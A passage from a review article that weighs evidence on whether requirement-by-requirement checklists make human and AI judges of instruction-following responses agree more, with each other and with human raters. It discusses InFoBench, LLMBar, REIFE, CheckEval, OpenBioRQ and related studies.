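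*A Retrospective Cohort Analysis Comparing Analytic and Holistic Marking Rubrics* covers 325 marks for medical students' research projects. When the markers gave holistic marks, from 2016 to 2018, the average gap between two markers was 6.63 points. When they used analytic rubrics, from 2019 to 2021, it was 3.46. The share of projects that needed a further marker to settle the difference also fell, from 18.7% to 6.8%. That looks like strong evidence until one checks the years separately:

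| Year | Method | Average gap between markers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | Holistic | 8.04 |
| 2017 | Holistic | 6.21 |
| 2018 | Holistic | 5.60 |
| 2019 | Analytic | 5.04 |
| 2020 | Analytic | 3.45 |
| 2021 | Analytic | 3.26 |

The gap was already shrinking before the new rubrics were introduced, and it fell by only 0.56 points in the year of the change. The markers may have been improving anyway, or the rubric may have needed a year to take effect. The figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

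Using a rubric doesn't guarantee good agreement either. Jönsson and Balan report that a widely cited 2007 review of rubric research, by Jonsson and Svingby, found that most assessments fell below the usual threshold for acceptable reliability. Drawing on the same review, HEQCO (2020), a public agency that advises on higher education in Ontario, says that analytic rubrics are often more accurate for judging individual students, while holistic ones are thought to be easier and cheaper for large assessments of whole populations. A benchmark that ranks models is closer to the second case because it averages over hundreds of responses, so random disagreement about any one of them matters less.

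Psychologists have run comparisons closer to the InFoBench one. The US National Institutes of Health had refused to adopt separate ratings for research proposals, saying that nobody had tested them on scientific material. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes responded with *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations* (2006), in which people at scientific conventions rated talks. Some gave a single overall rating and others rated five criteria separately. The separate ratings were more reliable across raters in four of the six sessions. The difference was statistically significant in three of those four, and across all six sessions combined. In a second experiment, with posters, the separate ratings were again more reliable, but the difference was not statistically significant.

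Of all these studies, this one probably supports the InFoBench result best, because each rater used only one method, so the order of the methods can't explain the gain. But separate ratings didn't help in two of the six sessions. Also, every talk was rated on the same five criteria, whereas the list of requirements in an instruction-following test changes with each instruction.

### Newer studies with human raters

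Nobody seems to have repeated the InFoBench comparison on instruction following with new raters. Huynh and colleagues study both kinds of rating on InFoBench, but they reuse the original experts' ratings, so they can't confirm that other raters would agree with each other in the same way.

The closest new evidence is from *LMUnit* (Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues, 2024), which found that expert raters agreed more when they checked responses against explicit criteria ("unit tests") than when they simply said which response they preferred. This extends the InFoBench result to pairwise comparison, which Qin and colleagues didn't ask their experts to do. But the study concerns response quality in general, and the raters were contractors for Contextual AI, the company that developed the method.

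Other recent studies measure how well people agree on item verdicts but don't test an overall score, so they can't show whether the same people would have agreed less on one. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), two reviewers checked AI answers to questions from Brazilian university entrance exams and agreed on 94.5% of 200 verdicts, for a kappa of 0.82. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), three people filled in checklists for open-ended tasks and reached a kappa of 0.62. Exam questions presumably have more definite answers, which would make the verdicts easier to agree on. Neither kappa is comparable with InFoBench's 0.53, which measures agreement on the winner of each pair.

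### Agreeing is not the same as being right

If the list for the hotel reviews left out the question about five positive and five negative reviews, three experts could agree on every verdict and give full marks to a response with ten positive ones. They would agree because none of them was checking for the mix the user asked for. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *JudgmentBench*, a comparison of rubrics and preferences on legal work, that raters can also converge on surface features only loosely related to quality.

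A shared total can also hide disagreement. If one expert fails a response only for an overlong review and another only for an overlong summary, both give it 7/8 but disagree on two of the eight verdicts. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) reports that people who marked students' answers to online research tasks in economics and medicine often agreed more on the summed score than on the individual criteria, partly because a strict verdict on one criterion can offset a lenient verdict on another. A decomposed score is therefore good for ranking responses but less trustworthy as an explanation of what went wrong.

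Agreement can rise without any gain in accuracy. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) shows this with AI judges instead of people. Clarifying the scoring criteria made the judges agree more with one another about the quality of summaries, but their agreement with human experts barely changed (−0.007, well within the margin of error).

*A comparison of holistic and decomposed judgment strategies in job analyses* found something similar when 115 workers rated what their own jobs required, using 13 scales on two occasions. Workers agreed more with one another when they made separate ratings and a formula combined them. But their overall judgments were just as stable over time and matched the ratings of supervisors and professional job analysts just as well.

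In *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments* (Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues, 2010), participants rated colleges overall and on each of four characteristics, and also chose between pairs of colleges. The combined separate ratings followed the four characteristics more closely than the overall ratings did, which is unsurprising because they were built from those characteristics. The more useful result is that they also matched participants' own choices between pairs better, although in the second experiment this held for a set of 10 colleges but not for a set of 60.

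The participants preferred giving overall ratings anyway. A third experiment, on job applicants, explored whether people like overall ratings because they make it easier to let in appealing but illegitimate criteria. People generally distinguished more sharply between the most and least relevant characteristics when they gave separate ratings. Separate ratings of job applicants are usually meant to keep other considerations out. Whether they should do so when judging if an AI followed instructions is less clear, because anything a rater wants to consider beyond the list may be a personal taste or a requirement that the list's author forgot.

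## Do AI judges match human raters better when they score requirement by requirement?

Few studies have an AI judge score the same responses both requirement by requirement and overall while changing nothing else. Most of the evidence comes from comparisons that each test something slightly different, and the results conflict. Lists of requirements clearly help when people write them, and can help when a model writes and then carefully refines them. Lists that a model writes in one go sometimes make the judge worse.

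### GPT-4's item verdicts on InFoBench

Qin and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same 250 responses and the same yes/no questions as their three experts. They treated the experts' majority answer as correct, and compared GPT-4 with the majority vote of three crowd workers.

| | Crowd workers | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | $187.50 | $19.40 |
| Time | 36 hours | 1 hour |
| Item verdicts matching the experts | 84% | 89% |
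| Same, Easy Set only | 90% | 93% |
| Same, Hard Set only | 81% | 87% |
| Pairs with the same win, tie or loss as the experts | 51.6% | 59.0% |
| Pairs with the opposite winner | 13.7% | 3.0% |

GPT-4 was more accurate than the crowd at about a tenth of the price. Its advantage shrank on the Hard Set when the researchers converted verdicts into comparisons between models. GPT-4 matched the experts' result on 52.4% of pairs, compared with 51.4% for the crowd, though it picked the opposite winner much less often (6% against 17%).

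An accuracy of 89% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the experts said yes, because if they mostly said yes, a judge that passed everything would also score well. Qin and colleagues don't report kappa or balanced accuracy, which would account for any imbalance between yes and no verdicts.

The experts didn't always match their own majority either. At least 12% of all verdicts were two-to-one splits on unclear questions. Each split leaves one of the three experts in the minority, so the average expert matched the majority on at most 96% of verdicts, even though each expert's own vote counted toward that majority. GPT-4 may therefore have been fairly close to a typical expert.

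A bigger gap in the experiment is that Qin and colleagues never asked GPT-4 to rate the same responses from 1 to 5, so there is no result for overall scoring to compare with the 89%. They showed that GPT-4 could replace crowd workers in answering the questions, but they didn't test whether the questions made GPT-4 a better judge.

### Pairs designed to fool a judge

Many later studies use LLMBar, a set of response pairs for testing whether an AI judge can identify which response follows the instruction. Its "Natural" pairs come from existing collections of human preferences, with some editing. In its "Adversarial" pairs, the response that fails the instruction has surface features that make it look better. If the instruction asks for a one-line answer, the wrong response might be a polished essay. The right choice is unusually clear in both sets, since human annotators agreed on 90% of the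 Natural pairs and 95% of the Adversarial ones.

For GPT-4 on the Adversarial pairs, *VERA* (2026) lists published accuracies of 73.1% with a plain prompt and 82.8% with a prompt that added general rules, criteria that the judge wrote for itself and a reference answer. Small judges trained with VERA's own method got only 65% and 70%. The explicit criteria may have helped GPT-4, but their effect can't be separated from that of the rules and the reference answer.

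### Giving the judge a checklist

Furuhashi and colleagues ran the most detailed test of whether a checklist makes an AI judge agree more closely with human raters. Their eight judges were GPT-4o and seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The judges chose between the two responses in each of 885 LLMBar pairs and directly scored the 250 InFoBench responses that the three experts had rated from 1 to 5.

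GPT-4o wrote all the checklists, in six ways. The researchers started with a basic prompt, then asked for half as many items or one and a half times as many. They also had GPT-4o criticise and revise a checklist, used a prompt from earlier work called "Ticking", and tried a method called "Specify", in which the items include the expected answer. A Specify item might be "Does the response give Mount Everest's height as 8,849 metres?" rather than "Is the height correct?"

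Every judge assessed each case ten times. When a case was a pair of responses, the researchers swapped their order after the first five assessments. They also tested selective use, in which the judge gets a checklist only if its first ten answers disagree too much. For example, if all ten answers favour the same response, the judge keeps that result, but a seven-to-three split might trigger the checklist.

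On the LLMBar pairs, six of the eight judges did worst with no checklist. This is unlikely to be luck, because if the seven settings made no real difference, only about one of the eight would do worst without a checklist. But the gains for small models were slight, and no type of checklist was best for every judge. GPT-4o, the strongest judge in the study, did best with Specify and worst with the self-revised list, even worse than with no checklist.

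Using checklists selectively made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type. The difference was significant for all six checklist types with GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B, five with Qwen2.5 7B, three with Qwen2.5 32B, and none with the other four judges. Judge size doesn't explain this pattern, since the judges with significant differences include the largest and two of the smallest.

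On direct scores, selective use made no significant difference in any of the 48 combinations. Having no checklist was never the best or the worst setting. (The published results list the same checklist type as both best and worst for Gemma 2 27B, so one of those entries must be wrong.)

Noisy human scores may be one reason for the difference between the tasks. Furuhashi and colleagues averaged the three experts' direct scores for each InFoBench response and rounded the result. The experts' scores correlated at only 0.35 on the Easy Set and 0.52 on the Hard Set. A better judge can't match scores this noisy much more closely, and 250 responses are too few to detect a small improvement. The result is therefore weak evidence that checklists don't help with direct scoring.

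### Items that seemed to make the judge worse

Furuhashi and colleagues also took checklists that had lowered Qwen2.5 7B's agreement with the human ratings and removed one question at a time to find which ones were responsible. They labelled a question "negative" if removing it raised agreement. About 40% of the questions in these checklists were negative, although most had only a small effect.

The researchers read the 204 negative items with the largest effects and judged 87% of them perfectly usable. Of these usable items, 77% overlapped with questions that people had written. So the questions that lowered agreement with human scores were often ones that human experts considered part of the instruction. The researchers suggest the human ratings may be the problem, since people giving an overall score may overlook or discount requirements that they would include in a list.

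Another possibility is that the labels are partly noise. One InFoBench task is to rewrite an email in a more professional tone, and several of the checklists included the same question, "Does the rewritten email maintain a professional tone throughout?" The researchers labelled it helpful in the basic checklist and harmful in the Ticking one. The judge and the task were the same, so the question's effect must depend on the other items or on chance.

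Some generated checklist items require things the user didn't request. For a request to identify the programming language of a short piece of code, one checklist included an item on whether the response recognised the "printf" function as characteristic of C. A response that only said "C" would answer the user's question but fail that item. The human rating of the actual response and Qwen2.5 7B's rating without a checklist were both 5, but the checklist moved Qwen's rating away from 5.

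Furuhashi and colleagues' judge fills in the checklist but still chooses the final score or preference itself, so none of these results test a decomposed judge. The study tests whether reading and filling in a checklist improves a judge's overall opinion. The researchers don't report whether applying a formula to the same answers matches people better or worse.

### Fifteen ways to choose between two responses

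A larger study, *REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2024), found that how the judge breaks up its task matters a great deal. It combined 25 open models with 15 judging methods to make 375 judges. The judges chose between two responses on LLMBar's Natural and Adversarial pairs, on MT-Bench (multi-turn chat) and on InstruSum (summaries written to specific requirements). The study presented each pair in both orders and compared the judges' choices with human ones.

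Four of the methods break up the judgment in some way. The table shows their average accuracy across the 25 models, next to that of a plain prompt that asks directly which response is better:

| What the judge does | Natural | Adversarial | MT-Bench | InstruSum | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chooses directly | 74.7 | 53.5 | 70.7 | 66.0 | 66.2 |
| Writes its own criteria first | 75.8 | 56.2 | 70.7 | 65.7 | 67.1 |
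| Compares each aspect of quality in a separate call | 77.1 | 42.3 | 72.5 | 62.3 | 63.6 |
| Lists detailed differences first | 71.2 | 49.5 | 69.2 | 61.8 | 62.9 |
| Compares all aspects in one call | 69.6 | 40.8 | 70.5 | 62.4 | 60.8 |

Writing criteria first raised average accuracy by about one point, which was statistically significant. Comparing aspects separately gave the best results of all 15 methods on the Natural pairs and MT-Bench, but on the Adversarial pairs it was less accurate than random guessing.

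A likely explanation is that the judges are scoring aspects of quality rather than the user's requirements. The wrong response in an Adversarial pair can be clearer, more detailed and better organised than the right one, and be wrong only because it doesn't do what the user asked. A judge that scores each aspect finds several points in favour of the wrong response and one against it. The earlier response that named the wrong capital of France won for the same reason.

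The problem persisted with stronger models. Liu and colleagues took the best result that any of the 25 models achieved with each method on the Adversarial pairs. The plain prompt reached 83.1%, compared with 73.0% for comparing aspects in separate calls and 65.8% for comparing them in one call.

The study also helps explain GPT-4's earlier improvement on the Adversarial pairs. Averaged over the 25 models, writing criteria raised accuracy on those pairs by 2.7 points over the plain prompt, writing a reference answer raised it by 4.0, and doing both raised it by 4.8. Much of the benefit for GPT-4 may therefore have come from having an answer to compare against. The most accurate method overall (67.9%) has the judge analyse each response on its own before comparing the two, which splits the work by response instead of by requirement.

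Liu and colleagues separately tested the prompts that three popular benchmarks use for their AI judges. All three did worse than the plain prompt:

| Prompt | Average of 25 open models | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 66.2 | 85.7 |
| Arena-Hard | 64.8 | 83.0 |
| WildBench | 64.0 | 82.2 |
| AlpacaEval | 59.4 | 81.1 |

With GPT-4o, WildBench's prompt did better than the plain one on MT-Bench (84.0% against 79.8%), but it scored nine points lower on the Adversarial pairs and nearly eight lower on InstruSum. WildBench's hand-reviewed checklists cover only its own 1,024 tasks, so these results test its detailed instructions to the judge, not the checklists. Benchmarks also combine hundreds of judgments to rank models, so a prompt that is slightly worse on single pairs can still produce a good ranking.

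None of the 15 methods checks an instruction's requirements one by one and adds up the results. The closest method has the judge write its own criteria, and it helped only a little. Weaker models also tended to gain more from elaborate methods. The best-suited method added 9.4 points for Mistral 7B but only 2.9 for Llama 3.1 70B, so today's judges, which are stronger, may gain less.

### Who writes the list

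More recent studies test judges that add up separate verdicts, and in these studies the quality of the list of criteria matters more than having a list at all. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, compared a plain preference judge with one that checks each criterion separately and picks the response with the higher weighted total. They measured both against about 10,200 human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers, so the data cover general chat as well as instruction following.

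| Source of the criteria | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None; the judge picks a response | 67.1% | 66.9% |
| Written from the request alone | 55.2% | 56.7% |
| Written after seeing sample responses | 64.7% | 65.9% |
| Refined, equal weights | 71.2% | 68.2% |
| Refined, less weight for overlapping criteria | 73.7% | 70.9% |

GPT-4o scored 12 points lower when it judged separate criteria written from the request alone than when it gave one overall score, but almost seven points higher when the criteria had been refined. To refine a list, a model drafts criteria from eight sample responses, then splits any criterion that more than two of the eight meet, because a criterion that most responses meet can't be used to tell them apart. It also removes criteria that repeat others or favour a weak model's response over a strong model's. On another test set, this process increased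 the average number of criteria from 7.4 to about 20.

That other test set, JudgeBench, consists of questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, where one response is objectively correct. There, criteria written from the request alone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 42.9%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The criteria may have favored the wrong qualities, but ties could also explain part of the drop. Short lists of yes/no criteria often give two decent responses the same total, and a tie can't match the correct answer because one response is always labeled better. Shen and colleagues' longer, more selective lists would produce fewer ties, so some of their advantage may come from finer distinctions rather than better criteria.

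In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the value of human-written lists more directly. Their annotators wrote two to ten yes/no requirements for each of 1,147 response pairs, using only the instruction. Standard judges and reward models agreed with the human preference on 40% to 47% of pairs, and judges that wrote their own lists agreed on about 58%. Using the human-written lists instead raised agreement by about another 27 percentage points.

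The comparison with standard judges isn't fair, however, because the researchers deliberately kept pairs that expose failures of holistic judging, such as ones where the rejected response was at least one and a half times as long as the preferred one or had better formatting. A judge swayed by length or formatting will do worse on these pairs than on ordinary ones. The gap between human and generated lists is more informative, because both kinds of list were tested on the same pairs. Only 8.8% of the pairs are specifically about instruction following, and the rest cover chat, coding, science and safety.

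The difference was even larger in *MultiChallenge* (2025), a benchmark of long conversations. AI judges matched experienced human raters only 36% of the time when they read the whole conversation and assessed the final response, but 93% of the time when they answered a yes/no question that a person had written for that conversation. Each conversation had only one question, so the improvement came from a person telling the judge what to look for, not from scoring requirements separately. The leading models of the time passed fewer than half of these tests themselves, and a judge that can't work out what the user wanted will struggle to notice when another model gets it wrong.

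*Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a follow-up benchmark for spoken conversations, suggests that such high agreement isn't unusual with written requirements. Six AI judges gave item verdicts on 1,712 cases that people had also graded, and their kappas with the human verdicts ranged from 0.77 for DeepSeek V3.1 to 0.87 for OpenAI's o4 Mini. A judge that passed nearly everything couldn't reach kappas this high. The researchers didn't ask for overall scores, so here too the high agreement shows only that current judges are good at answering specific questions.

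### Which human judgment should be the standard?

Most of these studies treat a person's overall score or preference as the right answer, so a decomposed judge can be marked wrong even when it judges every requirement correctly. If the user in the hotel example preferred Response B, a decomposed judge could get all 16 item verdicts right and choose Response A because it met more requirements, but the choice would count as an error.

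Using people's verdicts on each requirement as the standard has the opposite problem. It favors a judge that answers the same questions as the human raters, and a judge that gives only an overall score can't be measured against it.

In ComplexBench, the combined item verdicts agreed with people about six percentage points more often than direct scores did, even without dependency rules. This is more impressive because Wen and colleagues used people's overall choices between two responses as the standard, which should favour a holistic judge. It is probably the most relevant comparison for instruction following, though it doesn't show how a judge that saw both responses side by side would have done.

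In *JudgmentBench*, Yang and colleagues argue that there is no neutral standard for comparing the two methods, because each method itself defines quality. They therefore prompted Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to write responses at three intended levels of quality for each of 30 legal tasks, then tested how well each method recovered the intended order. Lawyers' pairwise choices correlated with that order at 0.91 on average, compared with 0.15 for their rubric scores. The gap was much smaller on single comparisons, where pairwise choices favoured the response intended to be better 66.9% of the time and rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time, against 50% by chance. AI graders showed the same pattern.

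That is serious evidence against separate scoring, although it comes from legal work and not from ordinary instructions. Its strength also depends on what the prompts changed. If the weaker versions were worse in ways the rubrics didn't mention, such as poor judgment about what a client needs to know, the rubrics were bound to miss it. That would be a flaw in the rubrics if the user asked for those things. Otherwise, the test was unfair.

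### When the humans disagree

People give different answers even when they make the same type of judgment, and the usual practice of merging their ratings hides this. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, studied this in software engineering, using human ratings of code summaries, code readability and the messages that programmers attach to changes. Six people rated from 0 to 4 how well each of 400 messages explained the reason for a change. For half of the messages, the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart.

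On those disputed messages, GPT-4 agreed with the median human rating more than individual people did, but the difference was not statistically significant. Its agreement with the median of the six human ratings was 0.63 (Krippendorff's alpha), compared with 0.57 between each person and the median of the other five. The humans' agreement with one another was only 0.40, but that is a less fair comparison because a median of several ratings is steadier than one person's rating and therefore easier to agree with.

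A second effect is that selecting cases on which the human raters disagree guarantees that the humans look bad, while the judge's ratings play no part in the selection. To measure this, He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place and used the other two raters to pick out disputed code summaries. The human "judge" then appeared to beat the other raters by about as much as GPT-4 Turbo had. Over all cases, the AI judges fell short of the human comparison. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than the older judges.

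These judges gave graded ratings rather than yes/no verdicts on requirements, but the lesson applies to InFoBench too. A study that reports how closely a judge matches the average of three experts should also report how closely each expert matches the other two. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether low agreement means the judge is poor or the experts disagree.

Rao and Callison-Burch compared human ratings with those of five AI judges that rate each criterion separately, on essays, dialogues and chatbot replies. Three judges were language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and two were decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return only probabilities. On all seven data sets with graded criteria, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human ratings. For essays by language learners, Jev and the language models had an average weighted kappa of 0.38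 with one another and 0.18 with the human ratings. With the Decider in place of Jev, these figures were 0.34 and 0.25. A single human rater reached 0.50 with the other human raters. Jev and the language models gave lower average ratings than people did on six of the seven data sets.

Scoring each criterion separately therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge will use a scale as people do, but essays were the extreme case. On four of the other five data sets that had several raters, the judges matched the human ratings slightly better than an individual rater matched the rest.

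In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) used a 32-billion-parameter open model to rate how well short texts followed an instruction, on a scale from 0 to 2. They also rated about 1,200 of the texts themselves. Agreement between the model and the researchers, measured by kappa, was only 0.46 for instruction following, compared with 0.62 for fluency and 0.78 for whether the text was about the intended topic.

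The judge and the humans disagreed on 371 texts. In 176 of these, the human gave a 1 and the judge gave a 2, and the researchers traced most of those cases to a single pattern. Given the instruction "Explain a belief", for example, the model would explain what a belief is instead of choosing a belief and explaining it. The judge accepted this, but the human raters didn't. Once the researchers allowed for that pattern, agreement on instruction following was close to agreement on the other measures.

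A yes/no question such as "Does the response explain a particular belief?" would probably have removed most of these mismatches, but only by specifying the reading the raters preferred. The instruction allows both readings, and using the question "Does the response explain what a belief is?" would have made the judge just as consistent while moving its scores further from the raters' scores.

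## Do different AI judges, and repeated runs, agree more on separate verdicts?

If a ranking of models changes when researchers switch judges or rerun the same judge, the ranking partly reflects the judging. AI judges usually agree more when they answer a fixed list of questions than when they give ratings, and rerunning a judge changes few of its answers. Writing a new list of questions changes the scores much more than rerunning the judge does, at least on the coding tasks where researchers have measured both.

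### Why combining verdicts steadies a score

Suppose a response meets a requirement and the judge has a 90% chance of saying so. Counting yes as 1 and no as 0, the verdict has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, or a standard deviation of 0.30. An average of several such verdicts varies less, because the judge seldom gets them all wrong at once. If each verdict has error variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the mean of *n* verdicts has variance

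(σ² / *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With six independent verdicts, the variance is 0.09/6 = 0.015, so the standard deviation is about 0.12. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the standard deviation rises to about 0.23, and adding items hardly helps because even an endless list would only lower it to 0.21.

Errors correlate when they have a common cause. A judge that overlooks the summary at the end of the hotel reviews will wrongly fail all three questions about it. Averaging also can't remove an error that is always in the same direction. If a judge passes every response that slightly exceeds a word limit, adding more verdicts on word limits won't make the score more accurate.

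Benchmarks average over many responses with either method. With 1,000 responses, a random error of 0.30 in each score shrinks to about 0.01 in the average. So when two judges rank models differently on a benchmark that large, they probably differ consistently in what they reward. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) states formally that collecting more test items reduces the error from the choice of items but not the error from disagreement between judges. If separate verdicts make judges' rankings more alike, they probably do so mainly by leaving less room for these consistent differences, and only partly by cancelling noise.

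### Three judges rank sixteen models

Malaquias Junior and colleagues tested this on 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. Three judges scored responses from the same 16 models: GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and Sabiá-4 from the Brazilian company Maritaca AI. In one condition, the judge used a checklist as guidance and gave one WildBench-style score from 1 to 10. In the others, it answered yes or no for each requirement, and the researchers used those answers to compute DRFR on a scale of 0 to 100.

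| Scoring method | Ranks shared by the two judges that differed most | Average rank correlation | Average gap between neighbouring models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checklist-guided overall score | 7 of 16 | 0.986 | 2.24 |
| Item verdicts | 14 of 16 | 0.998 | 2.22 |
| Item verdicts, filtered | 16 of 16 | 1.000 | 3.26 |

The rise from 7 shared ranks to 16 is a smaller change than it sounds, because a correlation of 0.986 already corresponds to only about five swaps between neighbouring models. With unfiltered item verdicts, the figures are possible only if one judge reversed one pair of neighbouring models and the other two judges agreed completely.

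The most important disagreement was over first place. When giving overall scores, Gemini 3 Flash put Gemini 3 Pro, another Google model, first, while the other two judges chose OpenAI's GPT-5.2. With filtered item verdicts, all three put GPT-5.2 first. Perhaps the separate questions stopped Gemini 3 Flash from favouring a related model. But GPT-5.2 had also written all the lists, after seeing three sample responses, one of them its own. If it listed the kinds of things it tends to include, every judge using the lists would reward those things, and this shared bias would look like agreement. GPT-5.2 may well deserve first place, since two judges had already put it there, but the experiment can't rule out this bias without lists from another writer.

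The judges also disagreed on some of the separate verdicts. All three gave the same answer 87.6% of the time. Each model's score pools almost 13,000 verdicts, and many of these disagreements either cancel out or shift all the models' scores in the same direction.

The researchers conclude that splitting up the judgment matters more than which model does the judging. That seems fair for these three judges, though the overall-score judges also had a checklist. The experiment has no human ratings, which the researchers leave to future work, so it can't show whether Brazilian users would rank the models the same way.

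### What the filters did

The last row of the table depends on five filters, which removed 4,512 of the 12,920 requirements (35%). They dropped:

- requirements that all 16 models met;
- requirements that no model met;
- "misaligned" requirements, which the two highest-scoring models failed and the lowest-scoring one passed;
- requirements on which GPT-4.1's verdict changed over three runs on one model's responses;
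- whole conversations with no requirements left, of which there were 19.

The first three filters relied on a majority of three judges looking at 16 models, and the researchers then measured agreement on the same judges and models. There was also only one swap left for the filters to fix. A convincing test would choose the filters with one group of models and judges and try them on another.

Filtering also increased the average gap between neighbouring models by 47%, which Malaquias Junior and colleagues describe as improved discriminative power. Most or all of this increase comes from dividing by fewer requirements. Removing a requirement that every model meets, or that no model meets, doesn't change how many more requirements one model meets than another, but that difference is then divided by a smaller total. If all the removed requirements had been of these two kinds, the gaps would have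 grown by 54% without any new information about the models. Unanimity on the remaining verdicts fell to 83.8% because the filters had removed the easiest ones.

The "misaligned" filter is the most debatable of the five. A requirement that the best models fail and the worst one passes may be badly written, but it may also reveal a real weakness of good models, such as a tendency to exceed word limits by being more thorough. Dropping such requirements makes the ranking look cleaner by discarding evidence against that ranking.

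Filtering items by agreement with people would be a better safeguard. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) used a similar approach on checklists for judging the quality of research studies. Rankings based on items where AI and human answers usually matched correlated with the human rankings at about 0.58 to 0.93. For items where the answers seldom matched, some correlations were near zero or negative. Part of that difference is expected because the items were sorted by agreement with people, but it still shows how much a total can depend on which items remain.

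### Twelve judges on summaries and dialogue

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared more judges, but on summaries and conversation replies rather than instruction following. Its 12 judge models ranged from open models with 7 billion parameters to GPT-4 Turbo. In the baseline method, G-Eval, the judge rates one quality at a time, such as fluency, usually on a scale of 1 to 5 for summaries and 1 to 3 for dialogue. CheckEval replaces each rating with 20 to 35 yes/no questions, such as "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?", and the score is the share of "yes" answers. People wrote the first questions and GPT-4o added variations. Every summary gets the same questions.

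The researchers report that CheckEval raised average agreement between judges by 0.45. This matches the average gain in Krippendorff's alpha over several groupings of the judges. Fleiss' kappa, which they also report, shows smaller gains:

| Judges and task | Alpha, ratings | Alpha, yes/no | Kappa, ratings | Kappa, yes/no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 12, summaries | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
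| All 12, dialogue | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Three large open models, dialogue | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Three GPT models, dialogue | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

Kappa is probably more reliable than alpha here. The two measures should be almost identical on complete yes/no data, as they are for CheckEval's answers. But when Lee and colleagues converted the dialogue ratings to yes or no, the large open models still had an alpha of 0.01 and a kappa of 0.57. Something other than disagreement between the judges, such as missing ratings or an error in the calculation, must be lowering alpha.

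That conversion tested whether yes/no answers agree more just because there are fewer answers to choose from. On summaries, it raised kappa among all 12 judges from 0.19 to 0.28, still far below CheckEval's 0.48. On dialogue, kappa rose from 0.34 to about 0.39, compared with 0.45 for CheckEval. For each method's three best judges on dialogue, the converted ratings agreed slightly more than CheckEval's answers (0.58 against 0.57). The researchers conclude that a large gap remains in every group of judges, which is true of alpha but not of kappa. The list clearly helped on summaries. On dialogue, much of the gain came from the coarser scale, and the list added little or nothing more for good judges.

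The two methods' figures also measure agreement on different things. The figures for ratings measure agreement on how fluent a summary is, while those for CheckEval measure agreement on individual questions, such as the one on spelling, and not on the total.

CheckEval's scores also matched human ratings better, with the average rank correlation over the 12 judges rising from 0.40 to 0.48 on summaries and from 0.48 to 0.56 on dialogue. The choice of judge mattered less too. The standard deviation of those correlations across judges fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on summaries and from 0.14 to 0.07 on dialogue, mainly because weak judges improved more than strong ones. On summaries, Llama 3.1 8B went from 0.24 to 0.41, while GPT-4 Turbo only went from 0.51 to 0.52. A few judges got worse, including Mistral Small on dialogue (from 0.58 to 0.47).

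To see whether averaging would improve the ratings, Lee and colleagues also had Mistral Large rate each dialogue reply three times, with random variation between runs, and averaged the results. The rank correlation with people's ratings stayed at 0.639. Most of the model's disagreement with people must have recurred in every run, so averaging could remove little of it.

Three people also answered the yes/no questions about relevance for 100 summaries, giving about 10,000 answers each. Their kappa was 0.53. The three large open models had a kappa of 0.88 on the same kind of question over the full set of summaries. When the researchers combined the people and models into one group of six, kappa was 0.49, lower than for either group alone. So the models seem to have agreed partly because they share tendencies that people don't have. In the formula above, this is a high correlation between errors,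 which is why a panel of AI judges can be almost unanimous and still be wrong.

### A frozen checklist for open medical questions

The largest reported gain in agreement between judges comes from *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026), a benchmark of 12,553 unanswered biomedical research questions. Responses can't be compared with a correct answer, so Jeong first had AI judges rate them on a few abstract qualities. The correlation between judges' scores was only 0.35, but it rose to 0.82 when the judges used a fixed checklist for each question.

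A strong model writes five to eight criteria for each question and gives each a weight from 1 to 3. Every judge uses the same list for every response. For a question about whether treatments aimed at the brain's waste-clearance system could slow Alzheimer's disease, one criterion is that the response must acknowledge that no such treatment has entered an Alzheimer's trial, and another is that it must not claim these treatments are proven. The judge marks each criterion as met, partly met or not met.

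The change from 0.35 to 0.82 is hard to interpret because Jeong doesn't say how many responses were scored. The new method also introduced question-specific criteria, a three-step scale, and a formula for combining the verdicts, all at the same time. As in the human experiment on InFoBench, much of the gain may come from telling all the judges what a good answer needs to contain.

In a second test, Jeong replaced the usual judge, GLM-5.1, with Claude Opus 4.7 on 2,498 responses from six models. The share of questions that each model "solved", meaning it scored at least 0.5 on the checklist, changed by at most 4.1 percentage points, and the top three models stayed in the same order. On individual responses, the two judges' solved/unsolved labels had a kappa of 0.65. This is good agreement, but the test included no overall score to compare it with.

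Agreement with medical experts hasn't been measured yet, but a small check on a related task gives some reason for caution. The same two AI models judged whether cited papers supported the claims attached to them, and their kappa with each other was 0.755. GLM-5.1's kappa with a human who read 50 of the citations was only 0.29, and Claude's was 0.51. The human wasn't a medical expert and the sample leaned towards disputed cases, so the AI judges may have been right more often than these figures suggest.

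### Running the same judge again

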